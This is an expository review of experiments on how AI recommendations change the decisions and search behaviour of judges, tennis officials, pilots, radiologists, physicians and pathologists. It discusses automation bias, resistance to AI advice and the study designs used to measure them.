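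After the change, judges made about 50% more lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. Part of that increase came about because the new policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had used in about 80% of cases before the change. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions to the recommendation, for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Even among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, the share of lenient bail decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

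Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if things go wrong. In the formula above, that would lower R. If R fell from 3 to 1, the judge would release people with a risk of up to 50% instead of 25%. Judges may also have taken the new policy as a sign of what the state wanted, which would produce the same pattern even if they didn't fear blame.

Elections provide a second test because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing the algorithm's accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This fits the blame model well, but an approaching election might make judges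 harsher toward high-risk defendants regardless of the recommendation.

Officials in professional tennis face the threat of blame but receive no advice. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system overturn it in front of the crowd. Correcting a mistaken "out" call is more awkward than correcting a mistaken "in" call, because the "out" call has already stopped play and the umpire may have to decide whether to replay the point. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) found in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* that officials became more reluctant to call "out". For balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1.

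Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials paid less attention once Hawk-Eye could catch their errors. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate before any correction was 1.1 points lower with Hawk-Eye, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result may not apply to a doctor who sees the AI's answer first, because the officials still had to make every call themselves and a mistake could embarrass them in public.

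### When attention is scarce

So far the expert has only had to decide whether to order one test. In practice, experts also choose what to examine and how closely. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use a "rational inattention" model, in which people can learn whatever they like about a case, but every reduction in their uncertainty takes mental effort. The machine accurately supplies part of the information without any effort from the person, who has to work out the rest.

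In models of this kind, the expert keeps examining a case until confidence reaches a stopping level. If both errors are equally bad, that level is

stopping confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/k))

where k is the price of mental effort relative to the benefit of being right. A rushed doctor with a k of 0.91 stops at 75% confidence, and an unhurried one with a k of 0.34 stops at 95%. Anyone who is already more confident than that doesn't look at all.

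In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, each can safely go home only if their blood tests are normal and a physical examination finds nothing serious. Forty have normal blood tests, and 20 of those would also pass the examination. The rushed doctor, working alone, is 80% sure that any given patient should stay, which is above the stopping level of 75%. The doctor therefore keeps everyone in without examining them and makes 20 errors.

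Now an AI reads the blood tests perfectly. The doctor keeps the 60 patients with abnormal results and is right about all of them. Each of the other 40 has an even chance of needing to stay, so the doctor has to examine them and stops at 75% confidence. This leads to five unnecessary stays and five unsafe discharges. The AI has halved the total errors and made the doctor work harder, but it has raised unsafe discharges from zero to five.

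The unhurried doctor, by contrast, would examine all 100 patients without the AI but only 40 with it. Total mental effort, measured by the reduction in uncertainty, falls by about a third, and errors fall from five to two.

Boyacı and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. In their model, machine input always improves overall accuracy, but it can make one type of error, such as false positives, more common. Its effect on mental effort depends on whether it resolves the case or gives the expert reason to keep looking. Effort can increase when people are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking, contrary to the common expectation that the busiest professionals will use AI to think least.

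However, the model assumes that the machine is never wrong about the part it assesses and that users always respond in the best way open to them. This rules out the main worry about AI advice, which is that people will reduce their effort when they shouldn't. The paper is also purely theoretical.

### Telling saved effort from bias

If doctors order fewer tests after seeing AI advice, any of these models could explain it. Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

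The most direct way to test whether experts skip checks to save effort is to tell them which cases the AI handles badly. A doctor who skipped a test for that reason should start ordering it again after learning that the AI is only 60% accurate on such cases. If the doctor still skips it, even though it takes little effort and could change the decision, saving effort is no longer a good explanation. Another way is to make the test effortless. Skitka's students were nearly in that situation, because they only had to glance at the gauges. By their own estimate of how often the aid was right, doing so would have raised their accuracy by 18 points. But they were also tracking a target, so even a glance took some attention away from that task.

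Researchers can detect the effect of blame by asking for a probability as well as a decision. Suppose a judge releases defendants at 20% risk when there is no recommendation, but jails a defendant at the same estimated risk when there is one. The judge then has a reason other than the risk. Making some decisions private and others open to audit, with the same advice in both, would show whether that reason is blame. If the stated probability is too high, the judge has misjudged the evidence or the algorithm.

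Agarwal and colleagues collected both probabilities and decisions from radiologists, and also timed them. The radiologists took about as long with the AI as without it, which doesn't support the idea that they looked less when they had it. But time is a crude measure of search, and the researchers decided which patients came with a clinical history, so the radiologists never had to choose whether to look for one.

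## Experiments that record which options and evidence professionals examine

Some researchers have recorded the options and evidence that professionals considered, such as the routes that pilots drew or the parts of a scan that radiologists looked at. In these experiments, a recommendation sometimes led professionals to stop searching and sometimes led them to start. Those who looked at more options didn't always choose better.

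### Pilots finding a way around storms

The flight-planning study by Layton and colleagues is more than 30 years old but unusually detailed. The researchers randomly assigned 30 pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to three groups: sketching only, suggestion on request and automatic suggestion. To request a route, pilots set the most turbulence and rain they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic suggestion assumed no turbulence and no rain, but pilots who saw it could still sketch or request other routes.

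Every pilot worked through the same four problems in the same order. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten in each group. "Both directions" means a pilot displayed detailed routes for more than one class of solution, such as north and south of the storm.

| Problem | What pilots did | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explored both directions | 4 | 0 | 0 |
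| 1 | Chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Explored both directions | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Went the computer's way (north) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Explored both directions | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | Chose the computer's first route (east) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Explored both directions | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | Went the computer's way (north) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the first problem, access to suggestions narrowed the pilots' search. All 30 pilots chose to go north, but most of the sketchers stayed further from the storm in case it moved. Their wider search gave them a safety margin, though not a clearly better plan. Layton and colleagues considered all the northern routes reasonable, and two of the sketchers used more fuel because they left their original course later than they should have.

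In the third problem, thunderstorms were scattered along the way from Cheyenne to San Antonio, some too tall to fly over. The computer first suggested a route to the east, between two severe storms that could have merged. The program did not account for this danger because it treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and rain, the computer proposed a safer route to the west.

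Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the eastern route explored both directions, more than in either of the other groups. Four of the ten still chose the eastern route, so at least three of those four had looked at an alternative first. Only one of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose that route.

Layton and colleagues base their explanation on what the pilots did and said. Several pilots in the automatic group started with the eastern suggestion and then produced a western route. When they saw moderate turbulence forecast at some altitudes in the last third of the western route, they rejected it on that criterion alone instead of comparing the two routes on everything that mattered. They had no other plausible route in mind, so they accepted the computer's suggestion by default. They also showed no sign of considering what would happen to the eastern route if the forecast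 was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer a western route to the one he had just chosen.

Skitka's students mostly failed to look at their gauges. These pilots generated another option and looked for evidence about it, but when they weighed that evidence, they held the alternative to a stricter standard than the suggestion. Counting the options explored would have made them look like the most open-minded group.

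The computer's suggestion doesn't explain all of the poor choices, however. The sketcher who flew east chose one waypoint at a time, each time avoiding the nearest storm, and never compared the two directions as a whole. He too said afterwards that west was clearly better. Another sketcher went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. The groups were also small. Even if the version of the tool made no difference, about 30% of experiments this size would show a gap at least as large as four against one. The pilots' spoken comments are stronger evidence of the suggestion's influence than the final count.

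On the second problem, the suggestions helped. Only one of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion took the slower southern route, compared with four of the ten sketchers. The storm looked easier to pass on the southern side, but that route had headwinds. The sketchers drew more routes, but three of them never opened the wind map.

Across the four problems, pilots with automatic suggestions explored both directions on 22 of 40 occasions, almost the same as the sketchers' 23. Pilots who had to request suggestions explored both on only 13. So the automatic suggestion did not reduce exploration overall, even though it seemed to on the first problem. The counting method may have favoured the automatic group, because a pilot who already had the computer's route on the screen needed only one more route to count as having explored both directions, while a sketcher had to draw two. Pilots may also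 have become more wary of the computer with practice, since the automatic group explored most on the last two problems.

In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups and concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can change how they assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. A pilot or dispatcher who has accepted the computer's assessment of the weather may therefore explore several routes without questioning the forecast they all depend on.

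### Where radiologists look

An AI mark on a scan can direct a radiologist to a tumour but also draw attention away from the rest of the image. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 breast-screening radiologists, who read mammograms from 150 women with and without AI. Half of the women had cancer. The AI marked suspicious regions and scored each from 1 to 100, while an eye tracker recorded where the radiologists looked.

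With the AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area, compared with 11.1% without it. They spent longer on the regions that contained a lesion, 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their total reading time hardly changed. Although they searched less of the image, they were more accurate. The chance that a radiologist would rate a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one rose from 93% to 97%. They also detected more of the cancers, 87.2% instead of 81.7%, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

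A narrower search can therefore be better, at least when the AI usually points to the right place. In RSNA's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggested that low scores had reassured radiologists in clearly normal cases and high scores had prompted a second, more careful look. The radiologists also seem to have done some searching before turning to the AI's marks. They had to click a button to display those marks, and they reached the lesions no sooner with the AI than without it. Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025) reports that Gommers and colleagues think this may be because radiologists began with their usual search.

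It is less clear whether the same would happen in a clinic. Hall quotes an editorial in which Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard, writes that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have cancer. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. A radiologist who expects almost every scan to be normal may stop searching sooner after a reassuring score than one who knows that many show cancer.

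Eye tracking has also produced the opposite result. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, asked three radiologists to look for lung nodules and masses on 180 chest X-rays. For one reading, the researchers added boxes to imitate an AI that detected 80% of lesions and wrongly marked 20% of healthy images. When a box marked a real lesion, the radiologists looked at it 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

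This is weak evidence that AI marks can widen a search. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have been slower with the boxes because the images and the task were new. The eye-movement analysis also left out every image on which the imitation AI was wrong.

The radiologists' results differed on twelve of those excluded X-rays, which contained a lesion but no box. One radiologist judged eight of them correctly without boxes but only two in the session with boxes, apparently taking the absence of a box as a sign that the lungs were clear. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes, with eight correct instead of seven and seven instead of five. The first radiologist agreed with the imitation AI on 95% of all the images. On those where a box marked a real lesion, this radiologist also looked at less of the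 lungs than the others did in both sessions. Three people are too few to establish a link between looking less and trusting the AI more, but their results show how an average could hide a serious problem for one reader.

### When the AI supplies another option

An AI system can influence doctors without telling them what to do. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of AI information, including risk scores, unusual features of a case, other doctors' treatment choices and direct recommendations. They asked 25 physicians in advanced training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Each physician handled three cases with different AI displays and one without AI.

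One patient, a man in his 70s, had been in intensive care for 52 hours and needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid in his body. Every AI display for this case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of them decided to give them to the patient. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered diuretics. One physician admitted that the idea might not have come up unless the patient's breathing had worsened.

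If the AI had no effect, a gap that large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the numbers alone are only suggestive, but the physicians' own accounts are consistent with them. Sivaraman and colleagues found that any display that mentioned a treatment, such as diuretics, could lead physicians to consider it, whatever else the display showed about it. The display could therefore add an option, but the experiment couldn't show whether that option was the right one, because there was no agreed correct treatment against which to judge the decisions.

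In another case, the AI prompted physicians to look for evidence. It flagged that a woman in her 60s had a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but a recent heart scan had found no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the warning looked for more information to resolve the conflict, and they concluded that she could tolerate more fluid despite the warning. None of the six who had no AI for this patient decided to give more than a litre.

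Information about other doctors' choices could narrow the options as well. In four cases, physicians explicitly turned against their own plan after seeing that few doctors had done the same for similar patients. For a woman in her 80s, many physicians were torn between fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Everyone who saw that most doctors had not given vasopressors to similar patients chose fluids. A treatment's popularity can be useful evidence, but doctors may have avoided vasopressors out of habit, and the display did not show their reasons.

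Physicians rarely accepted AI advice that conflicted with their first assessment. When they did, something surprising in the AI's output had first led them to reconsider the patient's condition. All six physicians who saw a recommendation to withdraw the man's second vasopressor accepted it, but most of the physicians in the study had reached a similar view of his condition.

Lists of possible diagnoses provide the clearest evidence that AI can widen the range of options. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The clinicians first listed possible diagnoses on their own, and the correct one was among their first ten about a third of the time. They then revised their lists using search engines and standard medical references, with or without an LLM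 designed for diagnosis.

Clinicians listed the correct diagnosis in their top ten 51.7% of the time with the LLM, compared with 44.4% with only the search engines and references. Their lists were also more comprehensive with the LLM. The gain is meaningful because the comparison group also had help. The LLM alone listed the correct diagnosis in its top ten 59.1% of the time, so the clinicians must have left out some correct diagnoses it could have supplied.

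The order of the steps probably matters. The clinicians had to write their own lists first, so the LLM could add to their ideas but couldn't stop them from forming their own. The trial therefore doesn't show what would happen if the LLM's list came first, as the automatic routes did for the pilots. Access to an LLM also doesn't always help this much. In the randomised trial of diagnostic vignettes that Sánchez cites, physicians with GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher than those without it.

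### When professionals cannot judge the alternatives

To address the pilots' problem, Layton and colleagues proposed having the computer show the best route in each direction, so that the pilot would have to compare them. They warned that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one that the computer had not found. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested a similar idea with marketing and sales professionals who used data at work but had no professional experience in programming or data science.

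In their first survey, ten of these professionals reviewed eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales. Llama 3.1, an LLM much weaker than today's leading models, wrote and ran the code for the analyses, and the participants read a plain-language explanation of each one. Virk and Liu gave them good reasons to be critical. A note with every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words, and the three who did best would receive a bonus.

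Despite a warning and a financial incentive, participants missed important flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the LLM was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, which half of the participants noticed. Most did not object when the LLM ignored holidays in its explanation of sudden sales peaks, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge. Participants were generally better at spotting errors in the LLM's output than at noticing omissions. The survey can't show that the AI made them less critical, because no group did the analyses unaided, but it does show that the warning and incentive were not enough to ensure careful checking.

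Virk and Liu suspected that people accepted the LLM's choices because they could not think of others. In a second survey, 18 participants saw analyses divided into steps. For half of the tasks, each step came with two plausible alternatives, such as a different statistical model or another way to measure its errors.

On four of the eight tasks, participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, but on three others they found fewer than those who saw only the clear steps. On the pricing task, eight of the nine participants with clear steps noticed that the LLM had tested only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. Virk and Liu think that technical alternatives may have distracted people from simpler problems.

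Even where the alternatives seemed to help, the additional flaws participants found were not directly related to those alternatives. The alternatives may have encouraged people to think harder without giving them options they could use. An intensive care physician who reads "diuretics" already knows what the drugs do and when they are dangerous, while a marketing manager who reads "support vector regression" may be unable to tell whether it would be an improvement. Some participants correctly recognised alternatives that were better than the LLM's choice, but neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained why they could do so when others could not.

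## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's surveys often couldn't tell whether an LLM had chosen a good method. Doctors, nurses and radiographers usually know enough to judge a diagnosis, and researchers can test whether they use that knowledge by showing them incorrect AI recommendations. A clinician who goes back to the scan or the patient's history should catch at least some of the errors. If accuracy falls sharply when the advice is wrong, many clinicians probably accepted it without checking it properly.

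Some researchers deliberately introduce errors, often by making up the AI's answers. Others use a real AI system and record what happens when it makes a mistake. The results seem to contradict each other. In a mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right. In a lung pathology trial, wrong advice misled pathologists in only 0.2% of their readings.

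### Planted errors and large falls in accuracy

In a mammography experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested rating was right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

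These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have chosen the correct rating 60% of the time on their own. Right advice would then have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40, and only the 40-point drop would count as harm. Without an unaided reading of the same mammograms, the fall can't be divided this way. Still, if the cases were equally hard, radiologists who ignored the suggestions would have done about equally well in both conditions, so the advice clearly had a strong influence.

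*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional references and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

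Three assessors who didn't know each physician's group scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the suggested next steps. Physicians given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, and those given the original ones averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points overall and 18 points for the first-choice diagnosis alone. These averages combine vignettes with right and wrong advice, so the gap on the three flawed vignettes was presumably about twice as large.

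Unusually, the score includes how physicians handled evidence against a diagnosis, but it combines this with everything else it measures. The trial also had no group without AI. Physicians with the original recommendations received three more sound answers than the others, so part of the gap may reflect that extra help rather than damage from the errors.

Clinicians seem to accept wrong AI advice even when they often see proof that the AI makes mistakes. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 vignettes each, 11 of them with a wrong recommendation. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost 10 points. They accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones.

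Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they leaned toward accepting it, even though the system was wrong more than half the time. They trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, yet accepted half of them. Over the session, their trust in the recommendations dropped by only about half a point. Choudhury and colleagues never asked participants for their own diagnoses, so we can't know how many would have made the same mistakes alone. The researchers also recruited through a paid online panel and did not verify that participants were clinicians.

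None of these three experiments measured the unaided baseline, which is one reason for caution about the size of the falls. Sánchez, whose review covers a mammography experiment on automation bias and a trial of AI-trained physicians, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or design-limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### Dermatologists who hardly moved

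Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They showed 24 sets of skin lesion images to 223 dermatologists, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw a simulated AI's rating and could then change their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

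The dermatologists kept their correct answers 86% of the time when the AI contradicted them, but adopted the AI's answer only 10% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had copied the AI every time.

When the AI disagreed with them, the dermatologists gave up 14% of their correct answers but only 10% of their wrong ones. If they had compared the advice with the image, they should have given up a larger share of their wrong answers than of their correct ones. Their strong resistance to wrong advice therefore doesn't seem to come from careful checking.

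The scoring probably exaggerates this. Küper and colleagues counted a benign lesion as correctly judged only at 40 or below, and a malignant one only at 61 or above. If a dermatologist moved from 38 to 45 on a harmless mole, the answer no longer counted as correct, even though it still leaned toward benign. If another moved from 80 to 55 on a harmless mole after correct advice, the score did not improve. The dermatologists moved the slider slightly further toward correct advice than toward incorrect advice, but only about a tenth of the way in either case.

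These dermatologists, then, were mostly resisting advice in general. They had to enter their own rating before they saw the AI's, and that first answer seems to have anchored them. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was correct, and in 1,245 of those the dermatologist's final answer was still wrong. This is a kind of closed-mindedness, but the AI can't have caused it.

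### A real system that was seldom wrong

The low rate of harm in the lung pathology trial has a different explanation. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with a real AI system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue and identifying where a tumour had started. Accuracy was 91.7% with the AI and 83.2% without it.

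The AI was wrong on only 15 of the 658 cases, which accounted for 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI. In 12 of those 120 readings, or 0.2% of all readings with AI, a pathologist who was right without the AI adopted its wrong answer.

But the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer in 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%). Guo and colleagues cite this high rate as a reason to design better interfaces, but it overstates the AI's influence, because in 81 of the 93 readings the pathologist also got the case wrong without the AI. The cases the AI got wrong were also hard for pathologists, who were right without its help in only 34 of those 120 readings (28%), compared with about 85% of the others.

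The AI's errors could do this kind of harm only in those 34 readings, and they did so in 12 of them (35%). The dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues gave up the same share of their correct answers when an LLM contradicted them. The two groups also adopted correct advice about equally often.

| Study | Harmful reversals per 100 decisions | Correct answers given up to wrong advice | Wrong answers corrected after right advice |
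|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 6.8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues | 2.3 | 35% (17 of 48) | 64% (110 of 171) |
| Küper and colleagues | 1.5 | 14% (82 of 569) | 10% (139 of 1,384) |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.2 | 35% (12 of 34) | 59% (473 of 797) |

Harm per 100 decisions was ten times as high among the dermatology physicians as among the lung pathologists, because the AI was wrong and the clinician was right in 6.5% of the physicians' decisions but only 0.6% of the pathologists'. The dermatologists in the third row behaved differently, but their rate of harm was still higher than the pathologists' because their AI was wrong nine times as often as the pathologists' AI.

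The matching 35% figures are based on few cases, so the true rates could differ considerably. Half of the pathologists also read the cases with the AI first and without it later, so "given up" means that a pathologist's two readings differed, not that anyone saw them change their mind. In 20 other readings, a pathologist was right alone and wrong with the AI even though the AI had displayed the correct diagnosis, so some of these differences did not come from following the AI.

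Pathologists reading the lung cases erred far more often by resisting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In 324 readings, the pathologist was wrong both before and after seeing the AI's correct answer, compared with 12 in which the pathologist switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. If the pathologists had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 97.7% of the readings.

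### Why the results differ so much

The results in the table depend heavily on the denominator, and even results with the same denominator can come from different tasks. Rosbach and colleagues counted only changes that crossed their 25% threshold, and by that count the AI caused more harmful reversals (38) than corrections (29). Yet the estimates moved closer to the truth on average. Many improvements did not cross the threshold, so they were not counted.

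Planted errors also differ from natural ones. Real systems tend to fail on blurred, rare or ambiguous cases, which the clinician might have misjudged anyway. Researchers who plant errors usually put some of them on cases that clinicians would have judged correctly, which creates more opportunities for harm. They also risk making the errors too easy or too hard to spot. Küper and colleagues chose at random which lesions the AI would misjudge, and these happened to be harder. Unaided dermatologists were right on 51% of them and 67% of the rest.

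Real AI is not always as reliable as the lung system. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested a model for X-rays of the arm and hand that had performed well in the laboratory. It was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. Ninety-four student and qualified radiographers saw its output, first as a heatmap over the image and then as a diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong. It also failed to improve students' accuracy on images that showed an abnormality. Participants' trust in the system fell during the study.

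Clinicians can't respond to an error rate they don't know. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had just seen ten correct AI suggestions in a row and had little reason to expect that almost a third of the next 40 would be wrong. So the fall in their accuracy doesn't prove that their trust in the AI was unreasonable.

The lung system's confidence scores showed where it was likely to fail. All 15 of its errors were among the 242 cases, out of 658, where it was least confident. The pathologists never saw these scores. If they had, they could have focused their scrutiny on those 242 cases.

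Reviews of older decision software give lower figures than Dratsch's. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which rates of harmful reversal ranged from 6% to 11%, and a 2017 review in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%. The 26% is a relative increase, so if 20 of 100 clinicians would make a mistake unaided, about 25 would make it with wrong advice. Much of this research covered tasks such as interpreting heart tracings and prescribing drugs, and used software far less capable than current AI, so the figures may not predict its effects well.

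Experiments with wrong advice do not measure the overall effect of AI. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 87 of which compared clinicians with and without AI. Of these, 76 reported mostly positive results, though many took place under controlled conditions and few followed patients. Clinicians can do better on average with AI and still make serious errors, because the AI is usually wrong in only a small minority of cases.

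### When a citation seems to support the answer

The reasons an AI system gives for its answer can change how clinicians check that answer. In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an LLM's answer together with passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. The LLM was wrong on about one question in eight. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the LLM's answer before making a final choice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

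How the physicians responded to a disagreement depended heavily on the passages:

| Disagreement | At least one passage seemed to support the LLM | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| LLM right, physician wrong at first | 77% switched (93 of 121) | 34% switched (17 of 50) |
| LLM wrong, physician right at first | 65% gave up their answer (15 of 23) | 8% gave up their answer (2 of 25) |

Resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35% when a citation seemed to support it. With such a citation, physicians followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. Without one, they were much better at telling the two apart, but they also did not adopt two-thirds of the good corrections.

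It was reasonable for physicians to be swayed by a citation. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one passage, the LLM was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they saw none. In the table, the disagreements with apparent support led to 93 corrections and 15 losses. Apparent support made physicians more accurate overall, but it also made the remaining errors harder to catch. A passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and Chanda and colleagues conclude that physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

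These physicians did look at evidence, which complicates the idea that people stop checking when an AI gives an answer. But the system had selected that evidence, and the researchers had told the physicians not to consult textbooks, colleagues or other sources, so they couldn't look for a passage that supported a different answer. Doctors outside an experiment could, but a convincing citation may make the effort seem unnecessary.

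The result doesn't prove that citations caused the deference. Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing and unconvincing passages at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the LLM's answer. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have been quicker to see support for it in the passages, even though they were told to judge the two separately. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. The researchers suggest a stronger test, which would attach supporting, merely relevant and contradictory passages to both right and wrong answers.

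Other kinds of explanation have a mixed record too. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, features such as heatmaps and confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret or clinicians more accurate. In 22, including some of those 38, certain formats increased mental effort or led people to infer more certainty than was justified.

### Experience and time pressure

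Experienced clinicians generally rely on AI less. They may be better at spotting its errors, or they may just be harder to persuade. Dratsch's results fit the first explanation. Very experienced and inexperienced radiologists did equally well with right advice, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by 36 points for the very experienced and 60 points for the inexperienced.

Knowledge of the field matters as well as years in practice. In a 2021 survey, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% of them correctly disagreed when the advice was wrong. GPs who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice. The 10% is not comparable with the dermatologists' 86%, because it may not account for GPs who would have been wrong anyway. But the difference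 is large enough to suggest that specialists resist wrong advice in their own field much more than generalists do.

Küper and colleagues' results fit the second explanation. The more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and kept more of their correct answers, but they also adopted fewer of its corrections. They were no more accurate than their less experienced colleagues, either before or after seeing the advice. In this group, experience seems to have made dermatologists rely more on themselves without improving their judgment of when to do so. Greater trust in the AI made them more likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong.

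Reliance on the AI also fell with experience among the pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study. The researchers estimated that experts with more than 15 years in the field scored about 0.17 lower, on a reliance scale from 0 to 1, than those with less than five. That comparison is weak because only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience. Reliance was slightly lower among experts who were confident in their unaided estimates and higher among those who were confident in their AI-assisted estimates. Confidence in the assisted estimates may have made experts careless, or agreeing with the AI may have made them confident.

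Less experienced clinicians also have more to gain. In the lung pathology trial, accuracy rose by 12.5 points among the four junior pathologists and 4.4 points among the four senior ones. A hospital that kept AI from junior clinicians to protect them from bad advice would also withhold correct advice from the clinicians who benefit most from it.

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by giving the experts a 10-second countdown for half of the tissue images. Harmful reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown (19 in 280 decisions in each condition), but the experts moved further toward the AI's estimate when hurried, with average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54. In a separate analysis, the experts gave their own estimate more weight than the AI's without the countdown (0.57 against 0.41), but weighted the two almost equally with it (0.50 against 0.48).

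When a harmful reversal did occur under time pressure, the final estimate was off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes such errors worse. With only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance, so this claim is less well supported than the finding that time pressure increased reliance on the AI.

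Relying on the AI may also have been a sensible response to the countdown. Working alone, the experts missed the true percentage by 13.6 points with unlimited time and 15.3 under pressure. With the AI, they missed it by 11.7 and 12.2 points, so hurried experts with AI were still more accurate than unhurried experts without it. In a clinic, pressure usually comes from a long queue of cases, and a pathologist can choose which ones to hurry. An experiment with a fixed countdown can't show whether busy pathologists save time on the cases where the AI is reliable.

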